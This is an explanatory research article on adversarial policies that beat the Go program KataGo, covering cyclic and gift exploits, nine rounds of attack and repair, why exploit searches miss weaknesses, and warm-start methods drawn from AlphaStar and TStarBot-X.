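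Tseng and colleagues trained a new cyclic adversary that won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this adversary to the training data, and by May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which captured larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

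Each repair stopped the adversary whose games it used, but a new search found another way to capture a ring each time. The repairs may have reduced the number of variants that work. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left the adversary fewer options.

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked was from May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing a larger design that month, but the team would have had to adapt their software to run it. Contributors have since supplied a very strong large network, in April 2026, and one of the new transformers is now the highest-rated network in the main training run.

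The announcements that KataGo's developers posted on the project's training site in 2025 and 2026 cover strength, speed and software changes, but give no results on cyclic positions. The site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, which seldom produce rings, so a network could top the list and still have the weakness. The most direct test would be to train the latest cyclic adversary further against one of the 2026 networks.

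Some indirect evidence comes from a transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained from scratch by self-play. They were testing Wu's proposal that KataGo's older networks have trouble with large rings possibly because they are convolutional and build up their representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. They estimated that the transformer reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. The original cyclic adversary, without adaptation, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a version trained further against it won 78% at 65,536 visits.

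Changing the design was therefore not enough to remove the weakness. But this transformer was trained for only 563 GPU-days, and never on cyclic positions. KataGo's new transformers belong to a much longer training run that began including such positions in 2022, so they may be harder to beat.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether a longer series of repairs would exhaust the cyclic exploits. They began with the original 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim against the latest adversary until the victim's win rate levelled off, then trained the adversary against the repaired victim.

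During a repair, the victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the other 82% against itself to preserve its general skill. This is a far larger share of adversarial games than KataGo's official training used. Nobody had to pick positions by hand, because the adversary produced useful ones by playing.

Each victim soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained on. The victims rarely reached 100%, though, even against an opponent that plays like a beginner, and they remained vulnerable at very low visit counts. They also lost some general strength, as the original network won 66% of games against the ninth victim when both used 4,096 visits.

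The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the ninth victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training, including what it inherited from earlier adversaries, took 26% as much computation as the victim's. The victim's total includes its original training and all earlier rounds of attack and repair.

The table shows the computation for each round, along with the highest number of visits the victim used while the adversary was training:

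| Round | Repair (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) | Highest victim visits in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The attacks took 5,114 GPU-days in total, about 18 times the 282 that the repairs took. A repair only has to teach the victim to beat one known strategy, while an attack has to find a strategy that still works. The compute needed for attacks therefore limited the number of rounds, and Tseng and colleagues stopped after the ninth because they had run out.

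All nine adversaries captured rings. The first put a small, safe group inside the ring, and the second put a very large one there. The fourth, fifth and sixth first claimed territory and then let the victim invade it, which cut off the group that ended up inside the ring. The ninth settled on a small diamond shape. A human who knew how to stop one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to stop them all, but the victims did not apply what they had learned from one variant to the next.

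### Adversaries that got stuck

Adversaries 5, 6 and 8 did badly against the victims they were trained to beat, especially when those victims used 16 visits or more. In round 5, the adversary trained for 862 GPU-days, more than three times as many as in round 1, and did not get past a victim with 32 visits. Someone who saw only that round might have concluded that the repairs had finally worked.

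The ninth adversary beat all nine victims, even at 4,096 visits, so victims 5, 6 and 8 all had a cyclic weakness that their own adversaries had failed to exploit. Tseng and colleagues think these adversaries probably got stuck refining the first attack that worked, but can't rule out that the three victims needed more training time to attack. Adversaries 6 and 8 also had fairly short training runs.

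Small decisions about how to train the adversary could make a victim look safe. In round 4, the researchers first trained the adversary against a partly repaired version of the victim, then moved it to the finished version at 64 visits, where it won only 3% of games. More training against the partly repaired version raised its win rate to 5%. The adversary improved when they restarted at 4 visits and gradually increased the number. They estimate that the detour wasted 420 GPU-days.

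Round 7 was due to stop after 200 million training steps, but the adversary's win rate began to climb noticeably faster at 190 million, so the run was extended. If the climb had started slightly later, round 7 might have looked like another successful repair.

Playing each new adversary against all the earlier victims, as well as the current one, can reveal that an earlier search missed an exploit, as it did here. This check needs no further training. It can't reveal a missed exploit in the latest victim, because no later adversary exists yet.

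The nine rounds are also a poor test for other families of exploits. Each adversary started from the weights of the previous one, which could already capture rings. The repairs never completely closed the cyclic family, so an adversary could keep winning by adjusting the ring. Tseng and colleagues found a different kind of exploit, the gift exploit, in KataGo's December 2023 network when they started the search from an adversary that had not yet learned to rely on rings.

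## Why a search from a random start misses exploits

The original KataGo network had both the passing weakness and the cyclic one, but the first search found only the passing exploit. Five things can cause a miss like this: an objective that a single exploit can maximise, rewards too rare to learn from, exploits that a weak player never reaches, a curriculum that favours early weaknesses, and training failures. Proofs or direct measurements support some of these causes, while others rest mostly on argument.

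### One exploit is enough for the highest score

In a game that can only be won or lost, an adversary's average score depends only on its win rate, so every exploit that always wins is a best response. If the victim has three such exploits, an adversary that uses one of them scores the same as an adversary that alternates between all three. Even a search method that always found a best response could therefore return only one of the three.

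A perfect method would also miss every exploit that wins less often than the best one. Suppose one exploit wins every game and another wins 90%. Using the second would lower the adversary's win rate, so no best response uses it. The developer would still want to know about both, because repairing only the first leaves a victim that loses 90% of its games to the second.

Many searches add to the basic win-or-lose reward, which tends to narrow the choice of exploits further. Gleave and colleagues discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per time step, so a win after 100 steps counted for 0.37 and a win after 200 steps for 0.13. Of two exploits that always win, the faster one therefore scores higher. In KataGo's training, according to Tseng and colleagues, a loss normally scores −1 but can score as low as −1.35 if the opponent controls the whole board, so larger wins presumably score more too.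 Wang and colleagues observed that the passing adversary's margin of victory kept growing after its win rate had reached nearly 100%, so the extra training refined the exploit it already had, perhaps because larger wins scored more.

### Rewards that the adversary rarely sees

Real search methods learn from the games they happen to play. Suppose a player has five moves to choose from each turn, and the victim has two weaknesses. Exploit A needs two exact moves and then wins 60% of games. Exploit B needs ten exact moves and always wins. Every other sequence of moves loses. An adversary that moves at random plays A's sequence with probability $(1/5)^2$, or 1 in 25, and B's with probability $(1/5)^{10}$, or about 1 in 9.8 million.

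| | Exploit A | Exploit B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact moves needed | 2 | 10 |
| Win rate after those moves | 60% | 100% |
| Expected appearances in a million random games | 40,000 | 0.1 |
| Expected wins in a million random games | 24,000 | 0.1 |

The best response is B, but the adversary will almost certainly learn A. It can't learn B one move at a time, because nine correct moves followed by a wrong one earn no reward.

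Learning A makes B even rarer. Suppose the two exploits begin with different moves, and training raises the probability of A's first move to 99%. If the other four moves share the remaining 1% equally, the probability of B's first move falls from 20% to 0.25%. B's full sequence then appears about once in 780 million games, even if the adversary still plays at random after its first move. For comparison, the search that found KataGo's cyclic exploit took about one million games.

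*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives a formula that explains the effect. Policy gradient methods, which include PPO, adjust a policy in the direction that most increases its average score. In the simplest version, the policy stores a separate number $\theta_{s,a}$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, and a higher number makes that action more likely. Training changes each number in proportion to

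$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\; \pi(a \mid s)\; A(s,a)$$

Here $V$ is the average score and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, such as the 0.99 above. $d(s)$ measures how often the adversary reaches state $s$, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ there, and $A(s,a)$ is how much better that action is than the policy's usual result. If the adversary almost never takes an action, that action's number hardly changes, however good it is.

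The formula also favours common exploits over rare ones when both always win. Suppose the adversary makes a single choice between three options. Two are exploits that always win, which it initially picks 10% and 1% of the time, and the third always loses. At first, the common exploit's number rises ten times as fast as the rare one's, so its lead grows. If training follows the formula in very small steps until the adversary wins 99% of games, the adversary ends up picking the common exploit 98.6% of the time and the rare one 0.4% of the time. A researcher who then watched 50 of its games would have an 82% chance of never seeing the rare exploit.

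An adversary's learning can stall when its wins become scarce. While training the adversary that found the gift exploit, Tseng and colleagues raised the victim from 4 visits to 8 in one step. The adversary's win rate dropped sharply and it made very little progress, so they added stages at 5, 6 and 7 visits. This doesn't show that scarce wins hid any particular exploit.

The example with A and B also exaggerates how hard it is to find something like the cyclic exploit, which works with many shapes and move orders. The adversary also reached it through an earlier exploit. A search is more likely to miss an exploit with no such intermediate step.

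### Exploits behind competent play

Some weaknesses appear only in positions that a weak player never reaches, so $d(s)$ is close to zero there. For example, an endgame mistake that costs the victim ten points changes the result only if the game is close. An adversary that is 100 points behind would still lose by 90, and a win-or-lose reward is the same for a loss by 90 as for a loss by 100.

The seki exploit in the repaired KataGo may be one that a search from a random start misses. It was worth 34 points in the published position, which would not have helped an adversary that was 100 points behind. The search that found it started from a checkpoint that could already play some Go, while the search from random weights found the cyclic exploit. But this compares one run of each kind, and something other than the adversary's initial skill could explain the difference.

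An unskilled adversary can also fail to carry out an exploit it has learned. Wang and colleagues' Go expert studied ten games that the cyclic adversary lost. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it played elsewhere and the victim escaped. The expert attributed some of these errors to the adversary predicting the victim's replies poorly, and thought its generally weak play might have contributed. If weak play spoils a known exploit this often, it probably makes new ones harder to discover too.

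An adversary that starts from random weights can learn some skill if the rules require it. In a sumo contest between simulated humanoids, a player that falls over loses at once, so Gleave and colleagues' adversary could not win by lying on the ground. It learned to kneel stably in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. The adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less often than ordinary opponents did. But kneeling stably takes much less skill than playing Go well, so this is weak evidence that a random start can reach exploits that need strong play.

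### Weaknesses that early checkpoints share

An adversary that starts with random weights has to train against weak versions of the victim first, so it begins by learning strategies that beat them. Each later stage rewards strategies that also work against the next version. An exploit that works only against the final network earns no reward until the last stages. By then the adversary usually has a winning strategy and seldom tries anything very different.

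Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's checkpoints have different weaknesses. They trained one adversary against the final 2022 network and another against the much weaker checkpoint 127, and each did better against the network it was trained against than against the other. In the 28-stage search, early strategies that beat the first victim, checkpoint 39, worked poorly against later checkpoints, and later strategies that beat the final network worked poorly against checkpoint 39.

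The team's expert suspected that checkpoint 39 often escaped the later attacks by luck. When it was far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack. An adversary whose curriculum begins with such a victim earns little reward for an exploit that depends on the victim ignoring a threat.

The number of visits the victim uses during training has a similar effect. When the victim plays without search, the adversary is rewarded for traps that a little search would reveal. The expert counted the moves between the victim's last chance to save the game and the capture of its ring, using 25 games from each of two adversaries. The average was 6.4 moves for an adversary trained against victims with at most 256 visits, and 8.4 for the final adversary, trained against victims with up to 131,072. Part of this difference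 may be due to the victims in the counted games, because the final adversary's opponents used 10 million visits instead of 1,600 and would have escaped from simpler traps.

These measurements show that exploits differ between versions of a victim, but we can only infer from them that the curriculum makes a search miss whole families of exploits. The cyclic search is partly a counterexample. Its adversary abandoned its early strategies as the victims improved and ended with one that worked poorly against the checkpoint it had started on. To test the inference directly, researchers could train several adversaries that differ only in their curriculum and compare the families they find.

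### Local optima, instability and network limits

A *local optimum* is a policy that no small change can improve, although a large change could. In Go, the best evidence that local optima make a search miss exploits is that some adversaries got stuck during the nine rounds of attack and repair, but a later adversary beat the same victims.

More training can also make an adversary worse. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, attacked victims in Laser Tag, a two-player grid game in which players score points by hitting each other with a beam of light. They trained five victims by self-play and three adversaries against each victim. On average, the adversaries overtook their victims in under 15 million steps but got worse after 20 million, although training continued to 50 million. Results varied widely, and some victims were hard to exploit.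 A researcher who kept only the last version of each adversary could lose a working exploit.

In their other game, Simple Push, one player tries to get near a target that only its opponent can identify. The attack failed until Czempin and Gleave added a channel that let the players send each other signals with no effect on the game. A perfect player would ignore the signals, but with 50 possible signals the adversary found ways to exploit its victim. Without the channel, the search may have missed an exploit, or the victim may have had no serious weakness to find.

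Training in Go is also hard to predict. Tseng and colleagues compared six adversaries that had faced at most about 1,000 victim visits in training. Three still won many games against victims with 65,536 visits, while the other three did not generalize to high visit counts. The successful three had used at least 3,671 GPU-days each, including inherited training, and the others at most 2,434, so more computation may explain the difference. Tseng and colleagues also suggest that the starting weights, the curriculum or chance made the runs diverge, but two of the six do not fit their proposed pattern.

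The adversary's network can also limit how much it exploits an agent. Timbers and colleagues compared an adversary that stored a table of values for every situation with one that used a neural network. Against a player that chose its actions at random in Leduc poker, the tabular adversary won 99.6% of what a best response would win, and the neural network adversary won 85.9%. The gap was smaller in the bluffing game Liar's Dice, at 97.4% and 94.2%. The neural network's shortfall may come partly from imperfect training and partly from limits on what it can represent.

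Against a Texas hold'em player that always calls (matches every bet), the learned adversary captured only 69% of the available winnings. Local best response captured 99%, but it had the advantage of a built-in assumption that its opponent always calls.

In Go, the small size of the adversary's network does not explain why the search from a random start missed the seki exploit, because the adversary that found it started from a checkpoint of the same size. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. used only this size for their adversaries, so their results do not show whether a larger network would find other families of exploits.

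### The argument for a random start

Gleave and colleagues expect a search from a random start to succeed even if self-play has left the victim in a local equilibrium. Such an equilibrium has a *basin of attraction*, the region of policies from which further training leads back to it. An adversary copied from the victim's self-play opponent would start inside the basin, and small improvements would return it to play that the victim already handles. An adversary with random weights plays very differently, so it probably starts outside the basin. Training can then lead it to a strategy that the victim never faced in self-play.

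Suppose a single number from 0 to 14 describes the opponent's strategy. The strategy's win rate against the victim has three peaks: 50% at 2, 90% at 8 and 80% at 13. The lowest points between them are at 5 and 11. Self-play has left the victim's usual opponent at 2. An adversary that starts at 3 and improves in small steps moves to 2, but one that starts at 6 climbs to 8 and finds an exploit.

The robot experiments support the argument, because adversaries from random starts beat victims trained by self-play. Those wins also show that the victims and their self-play opponents were not in a true equilibrium. The Go adversary that started from the victim's own weights made no progress, which is also consistent with the argument, although that was a single run. Gleave and colleagues did not measure the basin, and they say only that a random start is "likely" to lie outside it.

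But the argument is only about finding some exploit, not a particular one. In the example, every start between 5 and 11 leads to the peak at 8, so a search that starts there never finds the exploit at 13. Being outside one basin does not determine which other basin the adversary will enter.

Adding random seeds may uncover fewer new exploits than expected. Different random weights all produce nearly random play, so the runs begin with similar behaviour and tend to find the same common rewards first. If random play were rewarded for exploit A much more often than for exploit B, almost every seed would learn A. Starting from random weights can also make it harder to find exploits that require competent play, because a trained player's behaviour may already be closer to what they require.

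### What convergence proofs guarantee

Because the victim is fixed, the adversary faces a single-agent problem, and proofs about reinforcement learning can apply. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* provides the main guarantee, which is that the adversary's expected score approaches the best possible from every state as the number of updates grows without limit. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) states the conditions: the policy stores a separate number for every action in every state, training uses the exact gradient, and the step size is at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$, or about 0.0000001 with a discount factor of 0.99. Under these conditions, an adversary that learned exploit A would eventually switch to B.

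*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the gap to the best score shrinks at a rate of $1/t$ after $t$ updates, so ten times as many updates make the guaranteed gap ten times smaller. The proof assumes that training has a positive probability of starting from every state. The paper also discusses a point where the gradient is zero and to which any training run converges if it starts close enough.

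The $1/t$ rate hides a constant that can be enormous. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed problems in which the number of updates needed is at least

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{\Omega\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, and $\Omega$ means "at least a constant multiple of". The fraction $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter, or 100 steps at a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99. This is a worst-case result that holds even with exact gradients and a favourable starting policy, but many problems are much easier. According to the survey, learning is slow because the optimal actions have probabilities close to zero, as exploit B does once the adversary has learned A.

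One remedy is to penalise the policy when any action's probability gets too close to zero. With this penalty, the survey's upper bound on the number of updates grows with the square of the number of states. That is a large improvement, but for Go the square is around $10^{340}$. Gleave and colleagues' PPO settings included no bonus for keeping the policy random.

Large games break the conditions of these proofs in several ways:

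| Condition in the proofs | Situation in a large game |
|---|---|
| A separate number for every action in every state | A network uses the same weights for all positions, so learning about one position changes its play in others |
| The exact gradient | The adversary estimates the gradient from a sample of games, and an exploit that never appears in the sample contributes nothing |
| Training starts from every state with some probability | Games normally start from one position, such as an empty board |
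| Unlimited updates | Training stops when the budget runs out |

The Go adversaries also use a different algorithm, in which the network learns to imitate a tree search, so these proofs do not cover them. Even in a small game that meets every condition, the proofs guarantee only that the adversary reaches the best score, which it can do with a single exploit.

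## Changing where the search starts

An adversary learns from the rewards it finds early in training, so a search that starts elsewhere may find a different exploit. The main alternative to starting from random weights is a *warm start*, which uses weights from earlier training. Tseng and colleagues used warm starts to train six adversaries in Go, not counting those from their nine rounds of attack and repair. Five capture rings of stones, like the original cyclic adversary, and the sixth wins by a different exploit.

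These adversaries started with training games as well as weights from an earlier run. KataGo trains on a sliding window of recent positions, and a new run's window is small enough to cause overfitting, so the researchers filled it with positions from the earlier run. New games gradually replace these positions. By KataGo's formula for the window size, an adversary that starts from 227 million training steps would lose the last of them after a little over 20 million more. Most of the six runs lasted hundreds of millions of steps, so any lasting effect of the start must come from the weights and the play they produce.

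### Early and late points on the cyclic run

All the starting weights came from the run that produced the cyclic exploit. The *early checkpoint*, saved after 227 million steps, was the first version in that run to beat the final 2022 network playing without search. Tseng and colleagues used it to encourage exploration, since it could already beat a strong network but did not yet depend on rings. The other two starting points were the finished cyclic adversary, at 545 million steps, and the version trained further against KataGo's May 2023 network, at 713 million.

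The Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team traced how the adversary's strategy changed during the original run. About every 55 million steps, the expert looked at five games against each of four opponents: two earlier KataGo checkpoints, the final network without search, and the final network with 4,096 visits. At first the adversary did well only against the weakest checkpoint, and the expert found no consistent strategy in its wins.

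By about 220 million steps, the adversary had learned the exploit that preceded rings, which was to capture large groups that were short of liberties. It left many of its own stones around these groups in *atari*, where the victim could capture them on its next move. It also set up many *kos*, which are places where the players could capture single stones back and forth forever if the rules did not forbid immediate recapture.

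After switching to rings at about 270 million steps, the adversary still struggled against searching opponents until nearly 500 million steps. The expert attributes this to its continued use of many kos and stones in atari, which no longer always helped and often left fewer than three moves between the victim's last chance to escape and the capture. Later in training, the adversary lengthened this interval.

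The early checkpoint therefore comes only about 40 million steps before rings took over, and a minority of the groups captured at that stage were already rings. An adversary that starts there and learns to capture rings may just be repeating the original run's path.

### The gift exploit

Tseng and colleagues trained the early checkpoint against KataGo's December 2023 network, which had been trained on cyclic positions for a year. They raised the victim's search in stages from 4 visits to 512. After 1,697 more GPU-days, the adversary won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits. The researchers estimate that the network is already superhuman at 64 visits. The adversary's total training, including the checkpoint's, took about 6% as much computation as the victim's.

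The adversary wins by inducing the victim to give away two stones at a time:

1. The victim has one stone in a small space beside an adversary group that should be dead. It adds a second stone, although the adversary can capture the pair at once.
2. The adversary captures both stones.
3. The victim could now recapture one stone, but this would restore the board to how it looked before step 1. The *positional superko* rule forbids any move that repeats an earlier board position.
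4. The victim has to play elsewhere, and the adversary uses its next turn to complete a second eye, which makes its group safe.

The victim had trained under rules of this kind, and its network receives an input marking the moves they forbid. Offering the stones would not have helped the victim even without the rule, and a person could avoid the loss by not offering them.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page of annotated games on the project's website, follows one game. The victim estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when the gift was harmless, and did so repeatedly after that. Once the adversary made one eye at the top of the board on move 263, any further gift there would save the adversary's whole group. The victim made such a gift on move 344, and the group was safe three moves later. The victim made the same mistake on the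 left side on move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

This looks like a new family of exploits, because the victim's mistake involves a forbidden recapture and the exploit doesn't require a ring. It may have developed from the early checkpoint's tendency to set up kos, which also restrict recapture. The published analysis does not trace the adversary's strategy closely enough to tell.

The gift exploit weakens sharply once the victim has more than about 1,024 visits. Only a few moves separate the gift from the loss, so a deeper search can find it. The cyclic exploit, by contrast, can be decided many more moves before the capture. Tseng and colleagues also suggest that the gift adversary must keep the whole board in balance. The victim must search the area enough to favor the gift, but not enough to find the loss that follows.

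The adversary is so specialised that it won no games against the original 2022 network, even when that network had only 4 visits. But after the researchers reported the exploit, KataGo's developer found that older KataGo networks also misjudged positions from the adversary's games, so the weakness seems to be older than the December 2023 network. Searches against earlier networks may have missed it. After the developer added positions from these games to the training data, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Nobody has reported training it further against that network, so a variant may still work.

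### The same early start against another victim

Tseng and colleagues also trained the early checkpoint against the ninth victim from their rounds of attack and repair. Training the resulting *atari adversary* took less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim. It won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits, and it had stopped improving.

This adversary captures rings, even though the victim had trained against nine earlier cyclic adversaries. It gets the victim to build a long ring containing several *bamboo joints*, each made of two pairs of stones with a one-space gap between them. The joint is normally secure, because if the opponent plays one of the two points in the gap, the owner can connect at the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and then threatens to split one of the joints. The victim connects it, but that move fills the ring's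 last spare liberty, and the adversary captures the ring. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many stones the adversary had left in atari.

The early checkpoint also left many stones in atari and exploited the victim's tendency to fill its own liberties when connecting stones. The starting point therefore seems to have shaped the atari adversary's style, although it didn't lead to a new family. It may also have limited the adversary's strength. The ninth adversary in the main experiment won most of its games against the same victim at 4,096 visits, so a stronger attack was possible.

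### Starting from a cyclic adversary

The other four adversaries started from weights that already relied on rings, and all four still captured rings after training.

The *stall adversary* started from the finished cyclic adversary and also attacked the ninth victim. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096. It begins by passing for several moves. When it plays Black, the victim could win immediately by passing too, because White receives extra points for moving second. A KataGo setting prevented this, and the attack fails as Black when the setting is off. Tseng and colleagues think training with the setting off would have produced a different cyclic attack instead.

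The *vision-transformer adversary* started from the same point and attacked a transformer the team had trained to play Go. The finished cyclic adversary could already beat this victim occasionally, so the new run had some wins to learn from. *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, describes a typical game in which the victim controls a large, crowded centre. The victim captures the adversary's stones inside the ring, which would normally end the danger, but the adversary plays back into the space and builds a new group.

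The *continuous adversary* and the *big adversary* both started from the version of the cyclic adversary that had trained further against the May 2023 network. The continuous adversary trained on a curriculum of 17 KataGo networks released between August and December 2023. The researchers tested it on the December 2023 network, which was slightly newer than any of these. The big adversary trained only against the May 2024 network.

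Even so, the big adversary won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the continuous adversary. It had trained for about a quarter as long after the shared start. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the continuous adversary's long curriculum slowed it down and that it happened to find a narrow type of ring that was hard to improve. Adversaries that start from the same weights can therefore find different variants of the attack, some more effective than others.

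| Adversary | Starting weights | Victim | Family | Win rate (victim's visits) | GPU-days after the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | Early checkpoint | KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 1,697 |
| Atari | Early checkpoint | Ninth repaired victim | Cyclic | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 1,237 |
| Stall | Finished cyclic adversary | Ninth repaired victim | Cyclic | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) | 211 |
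| Vision-transformer | Finished cyclic adversary | Go transformer | Cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 409 |
| Continuous | Cyclic adversary trained to May 2023 | KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 1,098 |
| Big | Cyclic adversary trained to May 2023 | KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 293 |

All six adversaries used 600 visits in these matches. The gift, atari and stall adversaries searched slightly more than their victims in the matches at 512 visits, but this doesn't explain their wins, because each still won between 55% and 91% of games with 64 visits against its victim's 512.

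Testing whether a known family still works often takes less compute with a late start. Three of the four late-start runs took between 211 and 409 GPU-days, while both early-start runs took more than 1,200. But the late-start runs did not find any new families.

### How much the starting point explains

The search found a new family in one of two runs started from the early checkpoint and in none of the four started from the cyclic adversaries. This fits the idea that an earlier start leaves more room for exploration, but the evidence is weak. One success in two attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. And if the starting point made no difference and exactly one of the six runs found a new family, that run would have a one-in-three chance of being one of the two early starts.

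The nine rounds of attack and repair built on one another, so they are not nine independent tests. If they were, and each counted as a late start that found no new family, the chance would fall from one in three to two in fifteen, or about 13%.

Two of the victims faced both an early and a late start, so the two can be compared more closely. Against the December 2023 network, the early start led to the gift exploit and the late start to a cyclic one. However, the gift adversary's curriculum contained only the December network, while the continuous adversary trained against 17 earlier releases. The gift run also used about 600 more GPU-days, and the researchers changed several of its training settings partway through.

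The two runs against the ninth victim were more alike. The atari and stall adversaries both trained only against the finished victim, with up to 512 visits, and used the team's updated settings. Both ended up capturing rings and failed at 4,096 visits. So in the closest comparison available, changing the start produced a different variant of the same family.

Differences between the victims may explain why the early start found a new family against only one of them. KataGo's developers had trained the December 2023 network on selected cyclic positions, which may have made rings harder to exploit than gifts for an adversary with little experience of either. The ninth victim had trained on whole games against cyclic adversaries, but it may have had no gift weakness, or its remaining cyclic weakness may have been easier to find.

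The starting point may also affect whether an exploit still works against deeper search, since both adversaries that started from the early checkpoint failed at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an adversary that has already beaten a strong searching opponent may be less likely to switch to a fragile exploit. The stall adversary is a counterexample, and the researchers had expected its starting point to produce a stronger attack.

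### An experiment to isolate the start

A cleaner test would change only the starting weights. The December 2023 network would be a good victim because it is known to have at least two families of exploits. Researchers could attack it starting from random weights, the early checkpoint and the finished cyclic adversary, and repeat each search with several random seeds. Every run would need the same curriculum, settings and amount of further training. The curriculum would have to begin with opponents that even a random network could sometimes beat. Runs that start from trained weights would pass through these stages quickly.

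Someone who did not know where each run started would then examine games played by versions saved throughout the run and sort the exploits into families.

Suppose the researchers ran ten searches from the early checkpoint and ten from the finished adversary, and five of the early-checkpoint searches found a new family while none of the others did. If the starting point made no difference, all five successes would fall among the early starts only about 1.6% of the time. With two searches of each kind, even the clearest result, in which both early starts succeed and both others fail, would happen by chance one time in six.

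The twenty runs would take about 34,000 GPU-days if each used 1,697, as the gift adversary did. Tseng and colleagues estimate that training the December 2023 network took roughly the same amount. Smaller boards would reduce the compute needed per game. The gift exploit works on boards as small as 11 by 11, but some cyclic adversaries need larger ones, and the researchers recommend at least 13 by 13 for future work.

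Repeating the search from a single early checkpoint would measure only the effect of that checkpoint. It already had certain habits, and another random start might have led to different ones. To learn whether searches from early checkpoints generally find more families, researchers would need early checkpoints from several independent runs.

### Exploiters that start from human play

An adversary can also start from ordinary competent play, which might help it reach exploits that a weak player never encounters. The seki exploit in the repaired KataGo may be an example. The largest use of this approach was in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time.

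In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe DeepMind's program AlphaStar, which chooses from about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each of the thousands of steps in a game. The team first trained a network to predict the moves in recorded human games. Without any reinforcement learning, this network played better than 84% of ranked human players. All the agents in the next stage started from its weights.

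The reason was much the same as in the earlier example of an exploit that needs ten exact moves. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft but uses them badly, it will lose more often, so it learns to avoid them. Random exploration is very unlikely to find the whole sequence of building aircraft and using them well. A network trained on human games can already produce many such sequences.

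AlphaStar trained in a *league*, a growing collection of current and past agents that played one another. The *main agents*, which the team wanted to make strong, practised against a wide range of opponents. *Main exploiters* trained only against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, while *league exploiters* looked for weaknesses shared across the whole league. After adding a copy of an exploiter to the league, the team could reset the exploiter to the network trained on human games, so that it could search again without starting from its last strategy.

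The league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters, and it saved almost 900 players over 44 days. The main exploiters became less successful over time, which Vinyals and colleagues interpret as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. They also found that the main agents improved against separate test opponents trained to follow particular human strategies. But the exploiters kept restarting from the same human-trained network, so the main agents might instead have learned to handle the exploits that are easy to reach from there.

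Starting from human play may also make some exploits harder to find. AlphaStar's training penalised agents for moving away from the human-trained network's action probabilities. This kept human strategies in use, but it would discourage exploits that no person would try, such as the robot blocker's strategy of winning by lying on the ground.

Unlike the adversaries in Go, AlphaStar's exploiters trained against targets that kept learning. The team tested the value of human data in a simplified setup that trained only main agents, not exploiters, so the test doesn't show which exploits a search from a random start would have found or missed.

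### One human-trained network or several

Starting the search from a competent agent does not guarantee varied strategies. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) built a StarCraft II agent at Tencent with far less hardware than AlphaStar used. They trained a network on 309,571 human games between players of the Zerg, one of the game's three races. They then set up a league based on AlphaStar's design, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, all starting from that network. The agents grew stronger, but after five days of training the league still had very little strategic variety.

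The team then trained six more versions of the human-based network, each on games that featured particular units or strategies. A new type of exploiter started from one of these six networks instead of the general one. Other new exploiters started from past agents that still had weaknesses and trained them further. This league produced a much wider range of units and strategies.

This suggests that several specialised starts can be more useful than one general start. But Han and colleagues introduced the six networks and the other new exploiters together, so the starts alone may not explain the improvement. They also measured variety by the units and strategies agents used. Two agents with different armies might still exploit the same mistake, so more variety of this kind may not mean better coverage.

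Researchers could try a similar approach in Go, starting one adversary from each known family of exploits and others from networks trained on unusual styles of human play. An adversary started from the gift exploit might find more variants of that exploit, just as adversaries started from rings found more rings. Adversaries started from the human-style networks would be more likely to find new families, though researchers would have to test this.

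### Starting from a copy of the victim

The victim's own weights are the most competent starting point readily available, but there is little evidence on how well they work beyond one unsuccessful run by Tseng and colleagues against the original 2022 network.

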